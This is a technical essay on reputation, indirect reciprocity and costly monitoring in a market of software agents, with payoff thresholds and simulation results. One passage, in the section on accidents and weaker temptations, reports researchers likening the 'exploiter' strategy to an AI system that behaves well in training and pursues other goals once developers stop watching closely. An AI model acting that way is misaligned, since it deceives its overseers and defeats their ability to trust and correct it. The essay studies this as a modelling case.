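The threshold also assumes that partners refuse to help known cheats. Under image scoring, which marks every refusal as bad, a self-interested partner has no good reason to refuse. Its future depends on whether it helps, not on whom it helps, so if it gains from helping a good agent, it gains just as much from helping a cheat. Clark and colleagues point out that such a partner would treat the two differently only if it were exactly indifferent between helping and not helping. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* recounts that later theorists also showed that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable once agents sometimes fail to give help they intended to give.

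Rules for judging reputation that excuse a justified refusal solve this problem, but they require an observer to know the recipient's standing as well as the donor's action. In *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2011), the observers who assign reputations may lack this information, as may the players. The q in the threshold covers only what the next partner knows.

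Clark and colleagues ask whether cooperation can survive without that extra information, using a record of each agent's own actions and nothing else. They measure payoffs in units of what each agent gains from mutual cooperation. Let g be the extra gain from cheating a partner that cooperates, and l the loss from cooperating with a partner that cheats. For agents that live long and records with few errors, their strategies sustain cooperation only if

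g < l/(1 + l)

For the data market's prisoner's dilemma, with its payoffs of 5, 4, 0 and −1, g and l are both 0.25. The right side is 0.2, so the condition fails. It would hold if an honest agent lost more than 1.33 to a cheat, for example because the cheat also resold the honest agent's data. But if the loss were only slightly above 1.33, at most about a quarter of agents would be in good standing.

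This negative result doesn't contradict the threshold, which describes one agent's choice when its partners already reward good standing and refuse known cheats. In the donation game, whether those partners would keep doing so out of self-interest depends on the judging rule.

The threshold does not depend on the assumption that agents help strangers. If partners refused anyone whose record they didn't know, a good agent would receive qb on average and a bad one nothing, so the difference would still be qb, although honest agents would miss many good trades. Agents that can easily take a new name are a bigger problem, since they can leave a bad mark behind.

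### Enforcement among strangers

When nobody can see a record, q is 0 and the threshold implies that an agent never gains by being honest. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sometimes sustain cooperation anyway, even if each member knows only its own experience. If agents that have been cheated start to cheat their later partners, the cheating spreads until the original cheat finds few agents left that will cooperate with it, even if none of them know who started it.

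Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, showed that such contagious punishments work in large populations even when players are not extremely patient. He also found that the punishments can survive small amounts of noise and that cooperation can remain nearly efficient, contrary to what earlier theorists had thought.

The size of the market still matters. When agents meet in pairs, the number of defectors can at most double each round, so defection takes at least ten rounds to spread through a thousand agents and twenty to spread through a million. If δ is 0.9, the original cheat has a 35% chance of still trading after ten rounds and a 12% chance after twenty. Clark and colleagues note that contagion can't sustain cooperation when the population is large compared with the agents' patience. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*,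 associate contagion with groups too large for members to observe one another accurately, since small groups can watch and exclude a cheat directly. Contagion is therefore most useful in medium-sized groups.

It is also a crude way to protect a software market. The punishment falls mostly on agents that did nothing wrong, and a single program that always defects, perhaps because of a bug, would keep triggering it.

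Kandori's other main result is that a community can sustain any outcome that benefits all its members if each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that the community updates systematically. Results of this kind, which economists call folk theorems, show what self-interested agents could sustain, but not which of the many possible outcomes they will reach. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) notes that more recent work on anonymous matching has produced both new folk theorems and anti-folk theorems, which limit what agents can sustain. Results in this literature also depend on how much history the record keeps, how it changes after each action and whether agents can manipulate it.

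### How fast news travels

The threshold assumes that news of a defection can reach the very next partner. If the news instead takes L rounds to arrive, a cheat receives full help until then and loses qb per round afterwards. It saves c in every round from the start, so honesty pays when

δᴸqb ≥ c

With L = 1, this is the original threshold. In the example without upkeep, honesty is worthwhile only if the news arrives within eight rounds. With upkeep of 0.5 per round, the limit is four rounds.

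The factor δᴸ is the probability that the seller is still trading when the news arrives, so the number of rounds means little without δ. A program that makes a thousand sales a day may complete many thousands of rounds before the first complaint and still have reason to be honest, if it will probably be in the market next month. A seller that plans to close within a week has much less to fear from a complaint that takes three weeks to arrive.

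Raub and Weesie reached the same general conclusion in a 1990 model of reputation in social networks. They compared a society where people hear about their partners' dealings with third parties to one where they don't. In intermediate cases, where the news arrives late, longer delays made the conditions for efficient cooperation stricter.

Laboratory evidence gives less support to the idea that information about other people's dealings promotes cooperation. In *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016) followed the Raub and Weesie model as closely as they could in two experiments with 156 people. Participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money in groups of six. Some saw only the results of their own games, while others saw the results of every game in their group. The extra information did not promote cooperation.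 Meeting the threshold makes honesty profitable if others respond to reputation in the right way, but that response can influence people only if they expect it.

### Why everyone may still defect

Universal defection remains an equilibrium however high b, q and δ are. If no partner ever helps, agents in good and bad standing alike receive nothing, so a good reputation has no value and helping only loses the agent c. Glynatsi and colleagues confirm that always defecting is evolutionarily stable in their model for this reason. Clark and colleagues find that it is always a strict equilibrium in theirs, meaning that any agent that does something else is worse off.

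Suppose a fraction h of agents follow the reputation rule and the rest always defect. Good standing then brings an extra qhb per round. An agent that serves everybody it meets does better by cooperating only if

δqhb ≥ c + m

In the example without upkeep or accidents, h must be at least 0.44, so in a new market of 100 agents, honesty would become worthwhile once about 45 of them followed the rule. With upkeep of 0.5 per round, the number rises to 67. Below that number, each agent that looks after its own payoff has a reason to defect, which makes good standing worth even less to the others. A marketplace operator could reach the threshold by running enough cooperative agents at its own expense to make honesty worthwhile for everyone else.

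### Doubt about an agent's type

Agents may also stop short of universal defection if they aren't certain what kind of partner they face. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) studied two players who know exactly how many rounds they will play. If the players are completely certain about each other, reasoning back from the last round leads both to defect in every round. Kreps and colleagues then let one player believe there is a small probability θ that the other can play only tit-for-tat.

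Because of this doubt, a self-interested partner that defects first reveals that it is not a tit-for-tat player, and both players then defect until the end. If it instead plays tit-for-tat, the other player still has a reason to cooperate, because a real tit-for-tat player would return cooperation in every remaining round. Early in a long game, the self-interested partner gains more by continuing to imitate tit-for-tat than by defecting once.

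With the data market's payoffs, their proof shows that the self-interested partner copies tit-for-tat as long as more than 3.5/θ + 2 rounds remain. If θ is 10%, that means more than 37 rounds, and if θ is 1%, more than 352. The number of rounds in which either player defects has a limit that depends on the payoffs and θ but not on the length of the game. In a game of ten thousand rounds, a doubt of 1% therefore leads to cooperation in most of them. Kreps and colleagues note that their limits are loose, so cooperation may last longer than the formula guarantees.

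The doubt can be indirect. Suppose player A knows that player B is self-interested, but B isn't sure that A knows. B still plays tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving A, and A goes along with the pretence because it profits too. Some doubt of this kind is realistic in the data market, where buyers can't see sellers' prompts, but it would disappear if both sides could inspect each other's code and knew that they could.

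Doubt about payoffs has a weaker effect than the possibility of a tit-for-tat player, because only the latter guarantees cooperation. If the only doubt is whether one particular player prefers to answer cooperation with cooperation, both players still defect throughout. If each player has this doubt about the other, long cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is defection from the start.

Andreoni and Miller tested this theory with people in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it appeared to predict their behaviour well. In the theory, a player's reputation is the probability that others assign to its being a tit-for-tat player. Reputation is therefore a belief about moral trustworthiness, and a self-interested player can deliberately maintain it. The belief is most misleading near the end of the game, when a self-interested player has the least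 reason to keep pretending.

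## How network structure and judging rules change the threshold

The condition δqb ≥ c applies to a market where agents meet at random and all agree on who deserves a bad mark. In practice, many agents deal with a few regular partners and drop the ones that cheat. Observers may also disagree about whether an agent was right to refuse somebody.

### The number of neighbours

Among agents that copy successful neighbours, cooperation can survive without reputations if b/c exceeds k, the number of neighbours each agent has. Ohtsuki and colleagues derive this rule by comparing a cooperator and a defector that compete for the same empty place.

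On average, the cooperator has one more cooperating neighbour than the defector, whatever the value of k. That extra neighbour brings it b, but it also pays c for each of its own k neighbours. Its payoff is therefore higher than the defector's by

b − kc

If the data market is on a square grid, with b = 5 and c = 1 as before, and each seller deals only with the four agents directly beside it, the cooperator is ahead by 1 and selection favours honest checks. If each seller also deals with its four diagonal neighbours, k is 8 and the cooperator is behind by 3. Selection would then favour honest checks only if each check were worth more than 8 to the buyer or cost the seller less than 0.625.

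The rule b/c > k assumes that the network is fixed, that it has far more than k agents, and that selection is weak, meaning that payoffs have little effect on which strategies survive. In simulations, Ohtsuki and colleagues found that meeting this condition was necessary but not always sufficient, and that the rule worked better with 500 agents than with 100. The threshold rises to k + 2 if an agent reconsidering its strategy may also keep it.

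Selection never favours cooperation when successful agents reproduce first and then displace a neighbour, because the cooperator and defector that compete are neighbours of each other. The defector receives the cooperator's help, which cancels the cooperator's advantage of having one extra cooperating neighbour, and only the cooperator gives up payoff to help.

"Favours" is also a weak claim here, meaning only that a single cooperator takes over a population of N defectors with a probability above 1/N, its chance if payoffs don't matter. In a market of 500 agents that baseline is 0.2%, so a favoured cooperator may still die out nearly every time. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) adds that the critical ratio alone is not enough to determine which of two networks is better for cooperation.

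### Networks with unequal ties

Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, derived the threshold for any fixed network, including those where some pairs interact more often than others. A cooperator competes for empty places with agents two steps away, so it must earn more than they do. Whether it does depends on how often agents at different distances share a strategy.

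To calculate this, Allen and colleagues trace two agents' strategies back through the neighbours they copied until the two lines meet. The longer this takes on average, the more time the two agents spend with different strategies. Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average meeting times for agents at the two ends of a random walk of one, two and three steps. If t₃ is larger than t₁, selection favours cooperation when

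b/c > t₂ / (t₃ − t₁)

The difference t₃ − t₁ reflects how much more help a cooperator gets from its neighbours than its rivals get from theirs. The t₂ term appears because the rivals sometimes cooperate too, and then they also pay the cost. For four agents in a line, t₁, t₂ and t₃ are 53/21, 32/21 and 61/21, so b/c must exceed 32/8, or 4. The two-step time, t₂, is the shortest because a two-step walk often ends where it began.

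The table gives thresholds for several networks. The figures for stars, in which one hub deals with the outer agents, hold when there are many outer agents.

| Network | b/c must exceed | Does the data market (b/c = 5) pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Four equal neighbours each | 4 | Yes |
| Eight equal neighbours each | 8 | No |
| Eight neighbours, one of them dealt with five times as often as each of the others | 4.5 | Yes |
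| One star | No ratio is enough | No |
| One star with its outer agents linked in pairs | 8 | No |
| Two stars joined at their hubs | 2.5 | Yes |
| Many stars, with every hub joined to every other | About 1.5 | Yes |

Cooperation does best where pairs have strong ties. In the third row an agent still has eight partners, but (5 + 7)²/(5² + 7) is only 4.5. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019) call this number the "effective degree" in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*. A seller with hundreds of customers could therefore have a low effective degree if most of its trade is with two or three of them.

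Cooperation fails in a star network because each outer agent can only partner with the hub. An honest outer agent gets the same help from the hub as the cheats it competes with, but also loses c by helping. A marketplace where everyone trades through one central agent has this shape. Joining the hubs of two stars helps because outer agents copy their hub. An honest hub therefore comes to have honest partners and can then outcompete a dishonest hub.

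Allen and colleagues also calculated thresholds for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 agents. In 71% of them, cooperation could win if b/c was high enough, but the required ratio was always higher than the average number of neighbours, k. In the rest, cooperation could not win however high b/c was. So a designer who relies on b/c > k for an irregular network will usually be too optimistic.

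Other work does not assume that agents always play the same game or that they play in pairs. In *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026), the game changes with the players' behaviour. If that behaviour is certain to change the game, the threshold is always lower for the donation game with death-birth updating. *Public goods games on any population structure* (2024) derives a similar threshold for games played in groups.

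None of these thresholds involves a record. The reputation condition doesn't contain k, so honesty can still be worthwhile in a market with eight neighbours per agent, as long as δq is at least 0.2.

### Dropping partners that cheat

The longer a cheat takes to replace a lost partner, the more it loses. Suppose an agent trades checks with one partner at a time, earning 4 a round if both are honest and 5 if it alone cheats. With δ at 0.9, an honest agent expects 40 in all. If every victim leaves after one round, a cheat that finds an unsuspecting replacement at once expects 50. If each search takes one round, it expects only about 26. Cutting ties therefore deters cheating when new partners are scarce or can see the cheat's record, but it may deter very little in a marketplace with thousands of anonymous buyers.

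Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, simulated 1,000 agents with an average of 30 partners each. The benefit of cooperating was twice the cost, while the rule for fixed networks would require a ratio above 30. An agent with a defecting partner could try to move that tie to one of the defector's other partners, which was a sensible way to look for a cooperator because defectors also seek them out. Agents needed to know only how their current partners behaved.

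The agent with the higher payoff was more likely to decide what happened to the tie, but its advantage was small. A cooperator exploited by all 30 of its partners would still decide about 39% of the time against a defector that exploited all 30 of its own.

Cooperators died out when agents changed their ties slowly, but they wiped out the defectors once agents changed ties about four times as fast as strategies. Santos and colleagues found that this critical speed rises with the number of partners, because agents have more ties to move. Near the critical speed, the few cooperators that survived became hubs as other agents moved their ties to them.

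In this model an agent knows at once that its partner has defected, but the buyer of an address check may need weeks to find out that the seller skipped it. During that time, other sellers can see that skipping checks earns more and start doing the same, so a marketplace that makes it easy to switch sellers also has to make failures visible quickly.

### Competing to be chosen

Murray, Garg and Nagi (2021), in *Limited-Trust in Social Network Games*, study agents that compete for invitations to joint work. Each agent has a trust level, the most it will give up in one interaction to raise the two parties' combined payoff. In the data market, a seller would do the check only if its trust level is at least 1, because it gives up 1 and the combined payoff rises by 4. In each round an agent can accept every invitation it gets but can invite only a limited number of its neighbours. It invites the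 neighbours it expects to earn the most with, usually the most trustworthy.

In one example with seven agents, each sends two invitations per round. If all are selfish, a well-connected agent expects about 2.8 invitations. If it raises its trust level to just 0.01, all four of its neighbours invite it and its payoff rises from 14.3 to 18.0 per round. The group's average payoff barely changes, so the other agents together lose about as much as it gains. Most of the loss falls on two non-neighbours that compete with it for the same invitations. When all seven have a trust level of 2, every agent is better off and the average payoff rises by about 14.5%.

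Murray and colleagues then let agents choose their own trust levels, from 0 to 30, on the friendship network of a university karate club with 34 members. Each agent repeatedly picked the level that would give it the highest payoff, given everyone else's levels. When agents chose at random between equally trustworthy neighbours, most rose to the maximum trust level and stayed there. The average payoff was 21% higher than among selfish agents. On a Facebook network of 333 people, the gain was 22%.

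When agents instead settled ties by a fixed order, trustworthiness rose and fell in cycles. Each agent made itself slightly more trustworthy than its rivals until most had reached the maximum. The agents at the end of the order then lost every tie, so being trustworthy brought them nothing and they dropped to 0. Facing less competition, their rivals became less trustworthy too, until the whole network was untrustworthy and the cycle began again. Holding five of the tie-losing agents at maximum trustworthiness was enough to keep many others from falling back, but it raised the average payoff only from 26.5 to 26.9.

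These cycles depend on exact ties. When agents had to estimate one another's trust levels from experience, their estimates were almost never equal, and most levels moved between 23 and 30 instead of collapsing. A marketplace could bring the problem back by rounding its ratings and listing equally rated sellers in alphabetical order.

Agents also became less trustworthy when work was plentiful. If a hub with five neighbours sends at most four invitations, the neighbours compete for them. If it sends five, all the neighbours are invited regardless of how they behave, so they all become selfish. The hub never has to compete, because its neighbours have nobody else to invite.

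The model depends on agents keeping the same trust level for a while. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a short-sighted agent free to change its level at any moment would choose 0, because its neighbours would notice only later. They also assume that neighbours gossip truthfully about others and that all agents are equally able. They expect that an agent with more to offer could be less trustworthy and still attract more partners. If so, buyers who choose sellers by results alone may reward skilled agents that cheat.

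### Reputation on a lattice

In *Dynamic Evolution of Cooperation Based on Adaptive Reputation Threshold and Game Transition*, Yue, Xiong and colleagues (2025) simulated 2,500 agents on a square lattice and on a small-world network, where random long-distance ties shorten the paths between agents. Each agent has a reputation between 0 and 2, and the population's current average is the threshold between high and low. Two agents with high reputations play a game in which the payoff for cooperating rises with their reputations. Two with low reputations play an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and mixed pairs play one of the two games at random.

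Agents then copy neighbours according to a weighted average of payoff and reputation. Cooperation collapsed once the weight on payoff reached about 0.4 on the lattice and 0.25 on the small-world network. Yue and colleagues attribute the difference to the small-world network's short paths, which let changes spread quickly. Cooperation survived higher weights on payoff when mixed pairs often played the better game. When they did so nine times in ten, cooperators came to dominate the lattice even at a payoff weight of about 0.5. The starting distribution of reputations made little difference in the long run.

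This is weaker evidence for reputation than it seems. When payoff has little weight, agents copy a neighbour largely because it has a good reputation, whether or not that reputation increases its payoff. Owners of software agents are more likely to base that choice on earnings. The judging rule is also odd, because an agent gains twice as much reputation for cooperating with a defector as for cooperating with a cooperator, and loses reputation for defecting against a defector.

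### Three ways to mark a refusal

Suppose seller A skipped a check for an honest buyer, and A now needs a check from seller B. B knows A's record and refuses. Observers must decide what mark to give B, and three well-known rules differ on such cases.

| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good agent | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good agent | Bad | Bad | Bad |
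| Helped a bad agent | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refused a bad agent | Bad | Good | Good |

Under each of these rules, a mark lasts until the agent next acts as a donor, so with the usual figures a good mark is worth δqb, or 2.25, in the next round. B saves 1 by refusing A, the cheat. Under image scoring, B also loses its good mark, so it ends up 1.25 worse off than if it had helped. Under simple standing, it keeps its mark either way and gains 1 by refusing. Under stern judging, it would get a bad mark for helping, so it gains 3.25 by refusing.

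Image scoring spreads bad marks to agents that did nothing wrong. An agent that refuses a cheat gets a bad mark for refusing, the next agent refuses it because of that mark and gets a bad mark too, and so on. Glynatsi and colleagues use an equation for the share of agents in good standing. If all observers see the same marks and 1% of marks are wrong, the equation gives a long-run share of 99% under simple standing or stern judging, but 50% under image scoring. The share under image scoring falls to 50% at any error rate above zero, though more slowly when the rate is lower. At a 1% error rate, a market that starts with every agent in good standing has three quarters in good standing after 34 rounds.

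### The leading eight

An observer can consider the donor's standing, the recipient's standing and whether the donor helped. A judging rule must assign a mark of good or bad in each of the eight resulting cases, so there are 256 possible rules. Pairing these with the 16 possible rules for whom to help gives 4,096 combinations. As *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* recounts, Ohtsuki and Iwasa systematically examined when cooperation evolves despite errors and identified the combinations known as the leading eight.

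All eight rules give the same marks in five of the eight cases. A donor that helps a good agent gets a good mark, so a donor in bad standing can recover. A donor that refuses a good agent gets a bad mark. A good donor that refuses a bad agent stays good. Image scoring differs in this last case because it marks every refusal as bad.

The remaining three cases are a good donor that helps a bad agent, a bad donor that helps a bad agent, and a bad donor that refuses a bad agent. Each can earn a good or bad mark, and the eight possible combinations are the leading eight. The rules for whom to help are also almost identical. Everyone helps good agents, and good agents refuse bad ones. A bad agent helps another bad agent only under the two rules where helping would restore the donor's good mark and refusing would not.

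Of the leading eight rules, only simple standing and stern judging ignore the donor's own previous standing, so they need the shortest records. This is a practical advantage in a software market, though observers still need to know the standing of whoever the donor refused. According to Glynatsi and colleagues, people's behaviour mostly fits the principles behind the leading eight, but the evidence is mixed on whether people consider it justified to refuse a bad agent.

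When information is public, populations that use these rules are fully cooperative and stable against other rules, according to Murase and Hilbe (2023) in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*.

### When observers disagree

Public information here means that agents share judgments as well as an open record. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that in Ohtsuki and Iwasa's model, a central authority effectively assigns each agent's reputation and the whole population adopts it. When agents judge for themselves, they may see different interactions or misread the same one. They then disagree about an agent's reputation, and therefore about the reputation of everyone who deals with that agent.

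Suppose two rating services watch every sale in the data market and both use stern judging, but each independently misreads 1% of sales. Sellers use the first service's ratings to decide whom to help. If the services disagree about agent A, they will also disagree about any seller that deals with A, unless one of them misreads the sale. If the seller helps A, the service that rates A good will rate the seller good, and the other will rate it bad. If the seller refuses, the ratings are reversed. After 17 rounds the services disagree about a quarter of all sellers, and in the long run about half. By then the first service rates nearly every seller good, while the second rates about half of them bad.

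Under simple standing, by contrast, the two services would disagree about only about 3% of sellers. A seller that helps A gets a good mark from both, so most disagreements disappear. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* also finds that the leading eight recover from a single disagreement at different speeds, and that the key factor is the mark given to a good agent that helps a bad one.

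Leniency can also weaken cooperation, though. Under simple standing, an agent that helps everybody never deserves a bad mark. If 1% of agents are in bad standing, helping them too lowers an agent's payoff by only about 0.01 per round, so agents have little reason to keep distinguishing good partners from bad ones. Once fewer than 44% of agents still refuse cheats, cheating becomes profitable in the data market.

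In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested the leading eight with private judgements and errors of perception. Most of the eight were no longer stable. Even where one did evolve, cooperation could fall considerably when errors were common. *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction* (2018), a news report on the study, adds that in most cases the rules did not evolve.

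This is a serious problem for artificial agents that keep their own memories of one another. Raising q does not solve it, because an agent may know everything its partner has done and still think badly of it for refusing someone other agents consider a cheat. Such an agent counts as informed under the reputation threshold, but its response gives the partner no reason to be honest.

### Shared records, gossip and tolerance

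A shared record removes the disagreement, because everybody uses the same mark even when it is wrong. If 1% of marks are wrong and last one round, an honest agent in the data market loses about 0.02 per round to these errors. Hilbe and colleagues also conclude that stable cooperation depends on reliable information and synchronised reputations. However, an operator who alters a shared record misleads the whole market.

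Gossip can bring separate opinions closer together. If the two rating services compare ratings after every round and settle a tenth of their disagreements, they will disagree about 13% of sellers instead of half. If they settle half of their disagreements, they will disagree about only 2%. Which service changes its rating has little effect on these figures. But gossip works only if agents believe it. Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021), in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, describe two earlier computational studies in which players could fake their own reputations or misrepresent those of others. When outside information became unreliable, players tended to ignore it and rely only on their own experience.

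Another remedy is to replace the two marks with a finer scale, as Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) propose in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*. One misread sale can then lower a good seller's score slightly without making the seller count as bad. Clark and colleagues' lifetime counts have a similar effect when they allow an agent a few recorded defections.

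Tolerance can mean sometimes helping a partner in bad standing. Under image scoring, this breaks the chains in which one refusal leads to another. With 1% of marks wrong, helping bad partners one time in ten raises the share of agents in good standing from 50% to about 92%. Under stern judging, such help would earn the helper a bad mark.

Observers can also be tolerant by overlooking some refusals. If each observer decides privately which ones to overlook, this creates new disagreements, because one forgives a seller and another doesn't. A shared record avoids that by forgiving on everybody's behalf, and Murase and Hilbe study public rules of this kind, which assign marks with a set probability. Forgiveness also makes cheating cheaper. If the record overlooks a fraction f of refusals, the threshold in the simplest case becomes

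δq(1 − f)b ≥ c

In the data market, honesty still pays as long as the record overlooks no more than about 56% of skipped checks.

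## Simulations of costly checking and of learning agents

A skipped check can count against a seller's record only if somebody notices it, and noticing takes time or money. Most game-theoretic models leave out this cost, which is reasonable when checking is easy, as when people count their change at the till. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, argue that the cost matters more in online trade, and more still when the other party is a program that its owner may have designed to hide information.

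### Trust as checking less often

Han and colleagues modelled a population of 100 agents that meet in pairs and play a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 for an average of 50 rounds. Checking whether a partner really cooperated reduces an agent's payoff by 0.25. Agents that play tit-for-tat have to check in every round, while agents that always cooperate or always defect never check.

Their new strategy, the truster for short, begins as tit-for-tat. It counts its partner's cooperative moves and subtracts the defections. Once the count reaches 3, it cooperates and checks its partner's move with a probability of only 0.25 in each round. If a check reveals a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat. The exploiter, another new strategy, cooperates just long enough to win the truster's trust and then defects in every round.

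The table gives total payoffs for some pairings under these rules, over exactly 50 rounds.

| First agent | Second agent | First earns | Second earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Truster | Truster | 46.3 | 46.3 |
| Always cooperates | Truster | 50 | 46.3 |
| Exploiter | Tit-for-tat | 4.3 | −10.5 |
| Exploiter | Truster | 10.3 | −12.5 |

Two trusters do better than two tit-for-tat agents because each pays for about 15 checks instead of 50.

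Agents then copy one another, slightly favoring those that earn more. An agent copies another that earns 1 more per round with a probability of only 52%, so weak strategies sometimes spread by luck. Han and colleagues therefore measure a strategy's success by the share of time in which every agent uses it.

Trusters were the most common type as long as a check cost no more than about 0.3 (30% of the cost of cooperating). Tit-for-tat also did well when checks were free but became rare as their cost rose. When the cost was high, agents that always defect took over. But even when a check cost about as much as cooperating, cooperation was higher when the population included trusters and exploiters than when it didn't.

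### When an exploiter gains

Against a truster that checks one round in four, an exploiter cheats for about four rounds and then loses 43 rounds of cooperation, so it earns about 10, while another truster would earn 46. If the truster checks only 4% of rounds, the cheating lasts about 21 rounds on average, and the exploiter earns 44.9, compared with 48.8 for another truster. Exploiting earns more than trusting when the truster checks less than about 3.5% of rounds. In a 20-round game, that threshold rises to about 10%, because the exploiter has less future cooperation to lose.

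Han and colleagues' simulations follow the same pattern. An intermediate checking rate worked best whenever checking had a cost. When trusters checked too rarely, tit-for-tat won if the cost was low, exploiters won if it was moderate, and agents that always defect won if it was high. In the low-cost case, adding the two new strategies reduced cooperation, because tit-for-tat alone would have kept the cheats out.

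Han and colleagues also varied the stakes by multiplying all the payoffs while keeping the cost of a check the same. At a tenth of the usual stakes, checking was not worth its cost, and agents that always defect prevailed. At 1,000 times the usual stakes, exploiters dominated games of 20 rounds, although trusters could still do well if the games were long enough. Part of this result may come from the copying rule. Larger payoffs widen the differences in earnings between agents, so at very high stakes agents almost never copy anyone who earns less, and a lone cooperator's strategy can no longer spread among defectors by luck.

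The model probably exaggerates the harm to the victim. Against an exploiter, a truster gains 2.25 in the opening rounds, loses about 4 before it detects the cheating, and then loses another 10.75 by continuing to check its partner. If it could leave or stop checking, it would end up at −1.75 instead of −12.5.

### Accidents and weaker temptations

Perret and colleagues extended the model to two games in which cheating is less tempting. In the stag hunt, cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, and the only danger is that the partner won't cooperate. In the snowdrift game, cooperating is worthwhile even if the partner defects. Trusters were common in both games as well as in the prisoner's dilemma, but they increased cooperation mainly where the temptation to defect was high. In the stag hunt, agents that always cooperate do well once cooperation has started, and they never lose any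 payoff to checking.

Trusters increased cooperation more when agents made mistakes. At an error rate of 2%, the first accidental defection between two tit-for-tat agents occurs after about 25 rounds on average and starts a chain of retaliation. Two agents that already trust each other overlook three quarters of such mistakes, so on average one of them first notices a mistake after about 100 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the strategies based on trust increased cooperation most at error rates of 2% to 3%. When agents made mistakes, these strategies also increased cooperation in the stag hunt.

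A truster who doesn't check excuses accidents without having to find out why a partner failed, but excuses deliberate skips just as often. This probably explains why Perret and colleagues found more cooperation in the two milder games, but less in the prisoner's dilemma, when trusters checked 4% of rounds instead of 25%.

Han and colleagues also compare the exploiter to an AI system that behaves well during training and pursues other goals once its developers stop watching closely. In their model, such a system knows exactly when this happens. Han and colleagues call this the worst case for trusters and suggest that an agent should keep its trust threshold secret.

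There is some evidence that people use a similar strategy. Perret and colleagues cite a trust-game experiment in which participants checked their partner's past conduct less often when checking cost money, and less often in later rounds.

### The minimum checking rate

A truster checks for its own benefit. If agents share a record, their checks also inform later partners, and the amount of checking determines the observability q in the cooperation threshold, δqb ≥ c + m.

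Suppose every agent that keeps cooperating checks a share x of its encounters, at a price of k per check, and reports what it finds. If a bad mark lasts one round, a seller that skips its work loses the next partner's help only if the current buyer happens to check. Observability is then equal to x, and upkeep is kx. The threshold becomes

δxb ≥ c + kx

and solving for x gives

x ≥ c/(δb − k)

With the data market's values (c = 1, δ = 0.9, b = 5) and a price of 0.5 per check, agents have to check at least 25% of their encounters. The table shows how this minimum changes with the price.

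| Price of a check (k) | Minimum share checked (x) | Upkeep per round (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 29% | 0.29 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 67% | 2.00 |
| 3.5 | 100% | 3.50 |

Upkeep rises much faster than the price of a check because expensive checks make honesty more costly, so it takes more of them to keep honesty worthwhile. Above a price of 3.5, no amount of checking is enough. If the marketplace instead funds the checks with a fee on all agents, honest or not, the minimum stays at 22% whatever the price.

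Longer punishments reduce the amount of checking needed. If one failed check put a seller in permanent bad standing with everybody, checking about 3% of encounters would be enough at a price of 0.5. A low checking rate also makes permanent marks less dangerous for honest agents. If one attempt in five fails by accident and buyers check 3% of jobs, an honest seller gets a mark in only about 0.6% of rounds.

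When marks last one round, accidents raise the minimum share of encounters that agents have to check. At the same failure rate, that minimum is 42% if accidents count as defections and 32% if the record excuses them. A check that can tell an accident from a deliberate skip doesn't increase upkeep as long as it costs at most 25% more than a simpler check. For example, a data buyer could pay extra to see the seller's query log as well as testing a few addresses.

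### Why agents leave the checking to others

Each agent would still rather let the others do the checking. In a market of 1,000 agents, one that stops checking saves 0.125 a round and lowers the overall checking rate only from 25% to 24.975%. The other agents behave as before, and its record stays clean because it covers only sales. If half the agents stop, the other half have to check 57% of their encounters to make honesty more profitable for themselves than cheating, and if fewer than a third still check, even checking every encounter is not enough.

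The same problem appears among trusters. An agent that always cooperates earns 50 in a population of trusters, while the trusters earn 46.3 because checking lowers their payoff. But as agents that always cooperate become more common, cheats find more victims that never check.

Second-order free riders cooperate but leave others to detect and punish cheats. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, discuss an earlier finding that agents evading the cost of assessment easily destabilise cooperation. Their solution adds a prior assessment of the evaders. A marketplace could do something similar by recording which agents have paid their share of the checking costs. If partners refused to help agents that hadn't paid, an evader would risk losing 4.5 in the next round to save 0.125, so the marketplace would need to catch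 only about 3% of evaders to deter evasion. It could probably catch nearly all of them, since a missing payment is much easier to see than a skipped check.

Agents could also pay a specialist to record how others behave. In *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity* (2016), monitors do this for a fee. A monitor's costs rise with the share of interactions it observes, and they grow without limit as that share approaches 100%. For the interactions it doesn't observe, the monitor makes up marks that match the population's average.

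If 90% of sellers are in good standing, and a monitor observes half of all sales and makes up marks for the rest, 90% of them good, an honest seller gets a good mark 95% of the time and a cheating seller 45% of the time. The difference of 50 percentage points equals the share of sales observed, so the made-up marks add nothing to the incentive to be honest. A monitor that observes no sales still produces the right proportion of good marks, but it gives sellers no incentive to be honest. An operator can't detect made-up marks from the overall figures, so it has to repeat some of the monitor's checks.

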